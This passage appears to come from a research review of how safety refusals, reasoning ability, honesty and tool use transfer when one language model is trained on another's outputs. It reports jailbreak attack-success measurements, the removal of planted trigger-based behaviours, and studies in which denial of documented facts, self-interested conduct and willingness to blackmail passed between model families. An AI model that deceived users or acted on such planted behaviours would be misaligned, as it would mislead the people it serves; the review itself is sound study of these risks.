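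All six students were safest when both the chosen and rejected responses were their own. Their attack success rates ranged from 1% to 29%, compared with 30% to 66% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 16% and 56%. All the methods led to similar scores on general tests such as MMLU.

This result doesn't show that GPT-4o's refusals were bad examples. When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the student can reduce the loss by learning to tell their styles apart. That seems to have happened here, since the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps and a simple classifier could separate the two sets of responses nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues tried to find the feature responsible, using pairs with existing dataset answers as the chosen responses. ASR went from 51% to 49% when they matched the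 lengths of the responses, to 60% when they removed formatting marks, and to 53% when they matched the responses' relevance.

A fairer comparison pooled responses from eleven models, including the student, and used the reward model to select the best and worst. ASR then ranged from 4% to 39%. The student's own responses still gave a lower ASR in every case, but for Qwen2-7B the rates were 27% and 30%, a difference well within sampling error for 100 prompts.

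On another measure, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, the pool beat the student's own responses for five of the six students and tied for the sixth. Mistral-7B-v0.3 is the most extreme case. When it was trained on its own responses, its answers lacked a stock refusal phrase 68% of the time, but GPT-4o gave only 3% of them the highest harmfulness score. With the pool, the figures were 12% and 5%. The student trained on its own data had apparently learned to respond harmlessly without openly refusing, so a developer who wants clear refusals might prefer the pool.

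Before this comparison, Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned every student on 100,000 examples from two public collections, half of them about safety. The responses they call self-generated therefore came from students that had already learned to refuse from someone else's data.

### Students that can't yet refuse

Qwen3-8B almost always produced an acceptable response to ThinkSafe's harmful prompts, which covered familiar dangers. López-Ávila and colleagues had more trouble with political manipulation prompts, which the same model refused only 9.5% of the time before training. When instructed to refuse and given one attempt, it produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.9%). Their filter was also stricter because it required a refusal, not just a safe answer.

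The researchers kept those prompts and had the student try again, with up to four levels of increasingly forceful instructions, which left only 79 prompts without a refusal. They also tried pairing the failed prompts with general refusals that the student had written elsewhere. This supplies the missing refusals with little extra work, but they don't explain what is wrong with the particular request.

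Retrying wouldn't help a student that can't refuse at all, which may be true of a base model. The base models that Zhao and colleagues used could write their own data because they were given the label and reference answer, which supplied the conclusion. In this setup, another model or a person decides which requests to refuse and why, and the student puts the reasoning into its own words.

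## Reasoning ability after training on another model's text

Qwen3-1.7B lost reasoning ability in ThinkSafe's exchange of data, possibly because the data included reasoning about harmful requests. But training on more ordinary text can do similar damage. In 2026, researchers looking for ways to control untrustworthy models trained students on other models' replies to everyday chat prompts, a method they call off-model SFT, and many of the students became worse at hard mathematics.

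### What the students lost

The prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions that Fraser and colleagues also used. The students included three Qwen3 models with 4B to 235B parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After LoRA training, each student answered 200 questions from each of four tests, which were MMLU, MATH-500, a set of Olympiad problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

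Students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on the two mathematics tests, though the loss varied widely between pairs. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a hard mathematics problem needs a long chain of reasoning, so a developer who tests a student only on multiple-choice questions could miss the loss.

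Removing the mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference to the loss of reasoning ability, which suggests that the student models weren't simply copying bad mathematics. Retraining all the weights instead of using LoRA also reduced reasoning ability.

### Weaker teachers, surprising text and random damage

One of the four explanations the researchers tested was that a student imitates its teacher's level of ability, even when the training data contains no hard problems. But Qwen students also got worse with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as teachers, both of which are stronger than the students. The researchers then fitted a line relating each student's loss of reasoning ability to the difference in ability between student and teacher. It predicted a substantial loss for equally able models, and no loss only when the teacher was ahead by 0.13 (13 percentage points, if scores run from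 0 to 1). The teacher's ability still seems to matter somewhat, but most of the fit came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and whose text did the most harm. Without them the correlation fell to 0.389, so differences in ability would account for only about 15% of the variation in losses.

Another explanation was that surprising text changes the student's weights erratically. The perplexity of the teacher's text for the student was only weakly correlated with the loss of reasoning ability. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-3.1-8B. The lists had higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less damage.

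The experiment with number lists is evidence against high perplexity as the cause, but a large KL divergence between teacher and student could still be harmful. Perplexity is also high when the teacher's text is unpredictable. Suppose the teacher picks each number at random from 900 possibilities, and the student already predicts all 900 equally. The perplexity per number is 900, but the KL divergence is zero and the student has nothing to learn.

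The third explanation was that off-model SFT in effect adds random noise to the weights. Noise should make the student worse in every context, so the researchers checked whether the damage could be confined to one. In half of the training examples, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) named mode A and the reply was the student's own. In the other half, it named mode B and the reply was the teacher's. The trained student did worse at mathematics only when the system prompt named mode B, so training hadn't destroyed its ability to reason.

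With full fine-tuning, the two Qwen students showed the same separation, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes. Its teacher was Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers suggest that the two models' replies may have been too alike for the student to distinguish the modes. They couldn't explain why the decline occurred only with full fine-tuning.

### Reasoning in an unfamiliar style

The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's reasoning style but reasons poorly in it. Reasoning style includes how a model breaks up a problem, what it checks and how it sets out its working. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but stopped after training on Llama-3.1-8B's chat replies. Qwen's developers had used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning in its own style, so the improvement might not carry over to another style.

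The strongest evidence is how easily the loss can be reversed. The researchers took students trained on Llama-3.1-8B's replies and briefly trained them further on chat replies that the same students had written before the off-model SFT. This usually restored their mathematics performance quickly, and such a small amount of text, unrelated to the mathematics tests, could hardly have taught them mathematics again.

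Starting the student's answer with text it had produced before the training also helped. This might have worked only by giving away part of the solution, so the researchers gave the same openings to Llama models as a comparison. The damaged Qwen student improved much faster with the openings than the Llama models did.

If the style explanation is right, a student should also lose less ability when training doesn't change its reasoning. Two Qwen3 models whose written reasoning can be switched on and off kept their ability when they were trained on the teacher's replies with reasoning off and tested with it on. The number lists also fit this explanation, because they contain no reasoning to imitate.

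In another test, the prompt included ten examples of the teacher's replies during training but not afterwards. The student could then learn to take the style from the examples instead of adopting it by default. This prevented some of the loss of reasoning ability in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but was less effective in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. Examples written by a Qwen model never helped.

Student models trained on their own replies, written under an instruction to talk like a pirate, lost almost no performance except on IFEval, which penalises the pirate style directly. A large change in style can therefore be harmless, so the explanation for lost reasoning ability has to concern habits of reasoning in particular. These habits are harder to define and measure than vocabulary.

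Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems also did not consistently restore the students' reasoning, although rewarding correct answers might be expected to bring back an ability that was intact but unused. The researchers think better training settings could have recovered more. Giving a damaged Qwen student up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem narrowed the gap with the original model but didn't close it. Most of the loss therefore appears to be suppressed ability, but some may be permanent.

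### The disagreement about perplexity

Earlier researchers had attributed weaker reasoning after training on another model's text to the text's higher perplexity, a measure of how surprising it is to the student model. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 answer 1,000 training questions and then paraphrase the answers, which produced two sets with similar content but different perplexity. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B students on each set. In all 12 comparisons, the student trained on the lower-perplexity set scored higher on the subject it had studied. With GPT-4's answers, Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the lower-perplexity set and 23.1% after training on the other.

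In the same experiments, training on text from another company's model improved a student model's reasoning. Mistral solved 41.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems before training. It solved 25.8% after training on common-sense questions with explanations written by people, and 46.2% when GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Ren and colleagues conclude that text from one language model is familiar to another. That is true in comparison with human text, but the off-model experiments show that one model's text can still be unfamiliar enough to another that training on it does harm. Mistral also had little reasoning ability to lose, while the Qwen3 students were much stronger reasoners.

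Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested how the perplexity of individual training tokens affects forgetting. They trained Llama 3 8B on reference solutions to programming problems, and its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 35% relative to their starting values. When they excluded tokens with perplexity above 2.5 (between a fifth and a quarter of all tokens) from the loss, the scores fell by only 0.2%. When they instead trained the model on its own correct solutions, the scores rose by 3%. They conclude that training on a model's own text protects its abilities because that text contains few high-perplexity tokens.

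*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* found that neither extreme was best. Its authors trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics solutions from several teachers. The average loss per token before training was 0.55 on Magistral-Small's text, 0.65 on Qwen3-8B's and 1.36 on GPT-OSS-20B's. The trained students scored 47.6%, 52.0% and 42.7%. Text that is too familiar may contain little the student can learn from. The best predictor combined the loss with the rank of each token in the student's list of likely next tokens:

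$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})}$$

A low ratio means the tokens were improbable but still near the top of the student's list. Across five students and 11 teachers, lower ratios were associated with better later performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) could reconcile most of these findings. It traces forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens to which the student gives a low probability while giving a different token a high one. Suppose the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.6 whether the student spreads the rest evenly over 99 other tokens or puts 0.95 on one of them. Training takes a little probability from each of many tokens in the first case, but in the second it strongly lowers the probability of a token the student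 had firmly learned to predict. Leaving out the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty nearly eliminated the forgetting.

The harm to reasoning may come from text that contradicts the student's habits, which average perplexity measures poorly. Lists of random numbers have high perplexity but would contain few such conflicts, while another model's reasoning could contain many. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) similarly found that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. The experiments that trained students on another model's text did not measure conflicts or this divergence, so this explanation is untested on those students.

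### How much depends on the training settings

Some of the damage may come from training too aggressively. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations of tool use with different learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and batch sizes (how many examples go into each update). One run with lower values of both scored one point less on the new task than a more aggressive run, but kept 9.3 points more of the student's earlier abilities. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* also reports that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the loss of general capabilities.

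Lower settings didn't always solve the problem. On American bar exam questions, Joshi and colleagues' best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on earlier abilities, while a method in which the student learns from its own text gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. A short training run can also exaggerate the loss. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), students' scores in other subjects fell at first and then recovered as training continued, but safety got worse as reasoning improved.

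Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and a test of refusing harmful prompts, among their tests of the abilities a student should keep. Most of the losses were on these and the other tests in which the student writes out an answer, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A developer who chooses training settings by refusal rate alone could easily pick a run that damages reasoning. Testing every setting on every ability takes a lot of computation, but Joshi and colleagues made the same choices with three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, as with their full set of nine.

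### Remedies compared on one student

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, compared several remedies on Qwen3-8B, a student that already reasoned well. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the data consisted of 80,000 programming questions. The table shows the student's percentage scores on two programming tests and one mathematics competition.

| Author of the training data | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
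|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 55.1 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| Teacher | 41.3 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| Half the examples by each model | 45.5 | 11.9 | 61.6 |
| Student, guided by the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 | 62.3 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 14.0 | 64.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.9 | 12.5 | 69.1 |
| Both, alternating within the reasoning (TESSY) | 62.9 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

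Only the last method, TESSY, improved all three scores. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the steps that solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text where it changes from one kind to the other. The student then writes the final answer. The teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens, so the student could learn from a large amount of the teacher's text when the student wrote the connecting phrases.

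Huang and colleagues also compared TESSY with the teacher's unaltered text for three teachers. TESSY's advantage was 1.1 points with a larger Qwen3 model, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8 with GPT-OSS-120B. Differences in style therefore seem to do more harm between model families than within one, but with only three teachers, other differences between the models could explain the pattern.

Nobody appears to have tried TESSY on safety data. It relies on separating style from content, which would be difficult in a refusal because the tone and wording are part of what the developer wants to transfer.

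### Rewriting the teacher's answers

The simpler remedy is to have the student rewrite each reference answer, then train it on the rewritten versions. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this with Llama-2-7B-chat and measured how often it responded safely to harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix attached. The rate fell from 88.9% before training to 52.7% after training on Alpaca's original answers, which an OpenAI model wrote, but only to 86.2% after training on the rewritten ones. With OpenHermes, a collection written mostly by GPT-4, the rate was 61.5% with the original answers and 87.5% with the rewritten ones.

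These effects are large, although Yang and colleagues identified safe responses by keywords and used only fixed jailbreak suffixes. Their experiment also concerns refusals the student already had, whereas Zhao and colleagues' mid-training comparison came closer to testing transfer. In that comparison, training on the students' own versions worked slightly better than training on Claude's data.

Rewriting works only if the student can preserve the meaning. When Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite human solutions, 91% of its common-sense answers passed an automatic check but only 24% of its algebra answers did. *RAFT* (2026) also warns that rewritten answers can drift from the original meaning. In safety data, such drift could turn a careful answer about a dangerous subject into a harmful one, so the developer would need to rerun the safety filter after rewriting.

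A student that sees the answer in advance may also write poor reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares 800 correct solutions that a DeepSeek student wrote unaided with 800 that it wrote with the solution in view. The unaided solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens. The others averaged about 2,000 and contained fewer expressions of uncertainty. Training on such text teaches the student to reason as if it already knew the answer, which may explain why rewriting lowered the AIME score in the table by seven points. Safety data could have the same fault if the student knows beforehand that a request is harmful, because it would then practise justifying a refusal but not deciding whether to refuse.

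### Adding the student's own text

To reduce forgetting, a developer can keep the teacher's answers unchanged and add some of the student's own. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the student is as effective as its original pretraining data at preventing forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less forgetting when a student is trained on its own filtered answers to earlier prompts. These methods preserve abilities on the kinds of prompt being replayed. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, using the student's own output for half of the programming examples prevented just under a third of the performance drop on the two programming tests.

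The order of training may matter. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* describes an attempt to remove unwanted behaviours that researchers had planted in a Qwen3 student. Training on Llama-3.1-8B's replies removed the behaviours but made the student worse at mathematics. A short final stage of training on the original student's replies restored much of this ability without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour, and about 320 examples gave the best result. Mixing the student's own replies into the main training under a separate marker, much like the two-mode experiment, worked worse than off-model SFT alone.

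The same remedy, training the student on its own text, could undo a transfer of safe behaviour, because that text comes from the model whose conduct the developer wanted to change. In De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, further training on Qwen's own answers brought back much of the self-interested conduct that Claude's data had reduced. The planted behaviours mostly did not return, which may be because they appeared only in response to particular triggers. Self-interested conduct could be more closely tied to the student's usual way of answering. A developer who uses this remedy should therefore keep the final stage short and repeat the safety tests after it.

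### Training on final answers only

Leaving out the teacher's reasoning protected the two Qwen3 students in the off-model experiments, but *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes reasoning models that stop writing out their reasoning after training on answers without it. Pairing the student's reasoning with the teacher's final answer gave the lowest LiveCodeBench score in Huang and colleagues' table. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* attributes a similar loss to disagreement between the reasoning and the answer.

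Training on final answers alone may also teach too little about safety. ThinkSafe was less effective for some student models when the reasoning was removed from refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained students on only o1-mini's final answers, and those students became less safe and worse at mathematics. If a model decides whether to refuse while it reasons, training that doesn't change its reasoning may not change those decisions either.

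## Honesty: experiments on false statements and admitting ignorance

There is little direct evidence that honesty transfers from one model family to another, whether honesty means admitting ignorance or not stating things the model has learned are false. Most experiments on admitting ignorance trained student models on reference answers or on the students' own answers, and the clearest experiment on false statements covers only one political subject.

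### Why admissions of ignorance are harder to copy than refusals

A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so if the teacher is right to refuse, the student is too. But an admission of ignorance that is right for the teacher may be wrong for the student, because the demonstrations reflect the teacher's knowledge, which may differ from the student's. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that people decide which requests count as harmful, whereas the questions a model should answer depend on that model's own knowledge.

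John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the problem in a 2023 talk that the technology news site The Decoder summarised. Training data might, for example, pair a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this information learns to answer from the information it has. But if the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model doesn't have that information, it learns to make things up, even though the answer in the data is correct. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the data, as with Alpaca, and predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's output would make things up more often.

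Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that the student may learn to withhold answers it knows, because the teacher didn't know them. The table shows both errors for a student that knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and answers exactly when its teacher would.

| Teacher | Correct answers | Guesses | Known answers withheld | Correct admissions of ignorance |
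|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows 900, including the student's 500 | 500 | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Knows 300, all among the student's 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 500 |
| Knows 500, of which the student knows 350 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 |

With the most knowledgeable teacher, the student guesses on 400 of the 500 questions it can't answer. The last row shows the main concern when two similarly able models come from different families. They would score the same on a knowledge test, but the student would still make both kinds of error because its pretraining covered different facts from the teacher's.

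Leo Gao had described the same fault in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, for models that imitate people. Let $h$ be something the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, and let $x$ be what the demonstrator writes. The model's best imitation is

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as picking a plausible value of $h$ and writing as if it were certain. If a student model finds three dates for a battle equally likely, and its teacher always states the date without hedging, the student will pick one of the three and state it without hedging. Gao adds that nothing in the response shows that the model guessed.

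The table may overstate the problem. The student has no direct access to the teacher's knowledge, so it has to find some other way to predict when the teacher says "I don't know". Its own uncertainty may be a good predictor, because facts too obscure for the teacher are often too obscure for the student. Schulman noted that models seem able to tell whether they know the answer to a simple question. A student that learned to admit ignorance whenever it was uncertain would do better than the table suggests. One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT models had made up fewer facts after SFT than before it.

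### Training on facts the student doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested part of Schulman's argument. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, a large set of factual questions, 170 times each, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained copies of the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

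The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and did worse on the test. Gekhman and colleagues fitted its accuracy, in per cent, with

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

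where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown ones that the model has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them costs about four points. The harm also spread to types of question that were not in the training data, though it was smaller there.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of facts, half of which it didn't already know. It answered 93% of familiar questions correctly after one or two passes through the set, but only 78% by the end of training. When the set contained only known facts, it answered 96% correctly at the end. Developers often make several passes through their demonstrations, so the decline could start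 within an ordinary training run.

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that Schulman's explanation accounts for this decline. They taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. Training on either kind taught the model to answer questions it couldn't have known the answers to, so on Schulman's account both should have done similar harm. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than four with identifiers. The researchers conclude that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

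This result is about facts the model used to know. Schulman mainly worried that a model would guess about things it had never known. The model had no way to decline in these experiments, so they can't show whether it became more willing to guess. Each explanation could account for different errors.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which is closer to transfer between families because an OpenAI model wrote the answers. The student's accuracy on factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. It rose to 85.2% when the training also penalised changes in the student's predictions, measured by KL divergence from a snapshot taken early in training. It reached 86.0% when the researchers updated only the attention layers, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens. Both methods avoided the drop and kept most or all of the improvement in following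 instructions. The researchers did not compare these results with training on Qwen's own answers, so the small drop may have nothing to do with who wrote the data.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for Schulman's worry. Kang and colleagues found that when a model faces an unfamiliar question, its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data. A student should therefore answer such questions confidently if it was trained on a knowledgeable teacher's confident answers to questions the student didn't know, and say "I don't know" if it was trained on that response instead.

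Gekhman and colleagues tried the second option by replacing the answers to all the training questions the student didn't know with "I don't know". The student then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, that is 36% right, 22% wrong and 41% declined. When trained on the original answers, it had got 43% right and 57% wrong. The change therefore reduced correct answers by about seven percentage points and false ones by about 35. This worked because the researchers had first tested what this particular model knew.

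### Finding out what the student knows

Yang and colleagues turned such testing into a training method. They asked Llama-2-13B-chat 8,000 trivia questions, ten times each. In the simplest version, they counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right, and trained the model on one of its own correct answers. For the other questions, they trained it on a stock apology. In another version, they trained the model on all ten responses to each question, with an apology in place of each wrong one, so the proportion of apologies matched how often the model had answered that question wrongly.

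The table gives the results on other trivia questions, in per cent. The second column shows how often the model admitted it didn't know the answer to questions it couldn't answer correctly. The third shows how often, after training, it declined to answer questions it had answered correctly before.

| Method | Ignorance admitted | Known answers withheld | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
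| Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| Reference answers to unknown questions | 0 | 0 | 71.5 |
| Apologies for unknown questions | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| All ten responses, wrong ones replaced | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

The reference answers are a rough stand-in for a teacher that knows everything. About a quarter of them were facts the model could hardly have known. The student trained on the reference answers never admitted ignorance, and its accuracy on 1,000 easy questions that the model itself had written dropped from 100% to 87.7%. The students trained to admit ignorance stayed above 95%.

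Students trained to admit ignorance also did so on new subjects, but how often depended on the training method. Yang and colleagues asked about scientific papers from 2023, which the model couldn't have seen. The student trained on all ten responses admitted ignorance on 86% of these questions, compared with 34% for the student trained with the simpler method and 29% for a model given only an instruction.

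Yang and colleagues combine the two rates into an honesty score, the average of the share of ignorance admitted and the share of known answers given. In the earlier example, the student that copies the most knowledgeable teacher admits ignorance on 100 of its 500 unknown questions and withholds no known answers, for a score of 60%. The student that copies the least knowledgeable teacher admits all its ignorance but withholds 200 of its 500 known answers, for a score of 80%. The second student scores higher even though it answers only 300 questions.

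In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a similar dataset for Llama-2-7B-chat but counted a question as known only if all ten of its answers were right. After training, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on up to 79% of test questions. SFT made it too cautious, and training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced this. A stricter threshold marks more questions as unknown, so the model declines more often. Demonstrations from another model would also reflect its developers' choice of threshold, which the student's developer may not know.

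These experiments suggest that developers can copy the teacher's wording for an admission of ignorance, but should test the student to decide which questions should get one. Schulman similarly thought SFT could teach a model to express uncertainty or question a premise, but that reinforcement learning would have to teach it when to do so. Goldberg adds that if a model never says "I don't know", reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, so some demonstrations have to come first.

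*TruthRL* describes this kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, a penalty for false ones and acceptance of "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0 and a false answer costs $c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects to earn $p-c(1-p)$ by answering, so it should answer only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

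With a penalty of 1, the student should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. The developer sets the penalty, and $p$ depends only on the student, not on what another model knows.

### Confidence and calibration

A model has only partial confidence in many of its answers. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A developer might hope that a student model would learn calibration from a well-calibrated teacher.

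Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, included calibration in a broad study of what student models inherit from their teachers. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B answer the Alpaca prompts, then trained both models and Llama 2 13B on each set of answers. They compared the students on more than 26 measures, including length, social bias, toxicity and calibration error on two multiple-choice tests. The students did not always become more like their teachers. Llama 2 7B's responses more than doubled in length after training on Mixtral's answers, and Mixtral's more than doubled after training on Llama's, so the two students can't both have been matching their teachers. Some students became less biased after training on answers from a more biased teacher. If calibration behaves like these other traits, choosing a well-calibrated teacher does not guarantee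 a well-calibrated student.

A single response doesn't show how sure the teacher was. A teacher that gives four different dates when asked the same question four times evidently doesn't know the answer, but a dataset with one response per prompt contains only one of those dates, and it looks just like a date the teacher knows. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that training on one response per prompt makes each student's own answers less varied than they should be, while separately trained students still differ considerably from each other. They recommend using several teacher responses per prompt. This would preserve more of the teacher's uncertainty, but the student may be uncertain about different questions.

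A teacher's overconfidence can affect its students too. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% on multiple-choice questions but an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on its probabilities was also overconfident, with a confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's most likely next token, small teachers produced overconfident students, while larger teachers produced students that were underconfident about their less certain predictions.

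For agents, which act over many steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller students as largely untested. It predicts that the problem will grow with task length. The student's mistakes lead it into situations that the teacher rarely met, and a confidence measure fitted to the teacher will overestimate the student's chance of success in those that the teacher could have handled but the student can't.

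### Questions that no model can answer

Some questions are impossible for any model to answer. If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight, both teacher and student should ask for it. Differences in what the two models know don't matter here, so these demonstrations should be about as easy to copy as refusals, if the teacher supplies them.

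Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that many models that could serve as teachers would not admit ignorance when they should. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that lacked necessary details, rested on a false premise, concerned events after the model's training or had no agreed answer. No model did best on every kind of question, and larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones. A developer therefore can't pick a teacher for this purpose by its size or general ability.

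They also compared two reasoning models with the models each was built from. The first was DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1's text, and the second was s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made this worse.

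The DeepSeek student model lost honest behaviour after training on another family's text, but the teacher's family may not be the cause. Reasoning data consists largely of problems with a definite answer, so it gives a student few examples of when to stop and ask. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect with a different training method, reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, a series of Llama-based models, the stage that rewarded correct answers also reduced appropriate abstention. To tell whether the teacher's family or the type of data is responsible, researchers would need to train the DeepSeek student's original Llama model on its own reasoning about the same problems. The automated judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in these results may not be reliable.

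### False statements about things the student knows

Lying is harder to study than ignorance because it depends on what the model believes. Yang and colleagues leave lying out because they assume that models generally don't give false answers when they know the true one, unless a prompt or special training leads them to. Political censorship is an exception, since some Chinese models have learned to deny well-documented events.

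In 2026 a researcher tested whether such denials would pass to a model from another family. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The researcher trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on the teacher's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. An automated judge then checked the student's responses to 90 questions about China against the documented facts.

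A classifier found only four examples on sensitive Chinese subjects among the 20,000. Even after the researcher removed them, the student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for Llama before training. The researcher also found that negative emotion and a willingness to blackmail could pass between families.

The student's denials look more like lying than ignorance, since Llama hardly ever denied these facts before training. But a base model often continues a question instead of answering it, and so denies very little, which means some of the rise in denials could come from learning to give definite answers. Because the classifier looked for Chinese subjects, answers about politics elsewhere may also have taught the student something relevant.

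The researcher then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts in the test when Qwen had answered these prompts, and about 5% when the answers came from Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google model that answered honestly. The added prompts made up about 3% of the data, and the other 20,000 answers still came from Qwen.

This is the most direct evidence that honest statements can transfer between families, because the Llama student followed Gemma's example on questions that weren't in its training data. The conditions were favourable, though. Llama probably knew most of the facts already, so Gemma's answers didn't require it to assert things it had never learned, and all the test questions were on the same subject as the 660 prompts. A developer would also have to know what a teacher lies about before collecting honest answers on that subject,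 and the ordinary-looking training data in this experiment gave almost no sign of it.

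## Tool use: experiments on agents trained from another model's actions

A demonstration for an agent, often called a trace, starts with a task and then alternates between observations, which the software returns, and actions, which are the teacher's tool calls, such as a command to search a database or send a message. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, describe an agent as a rule that picks each action from the task and everything that has happened so far:

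$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q,\, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $q$ is the task, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Training works as it does for chat, except that the loss covers only the tokens in the teacher's actions.

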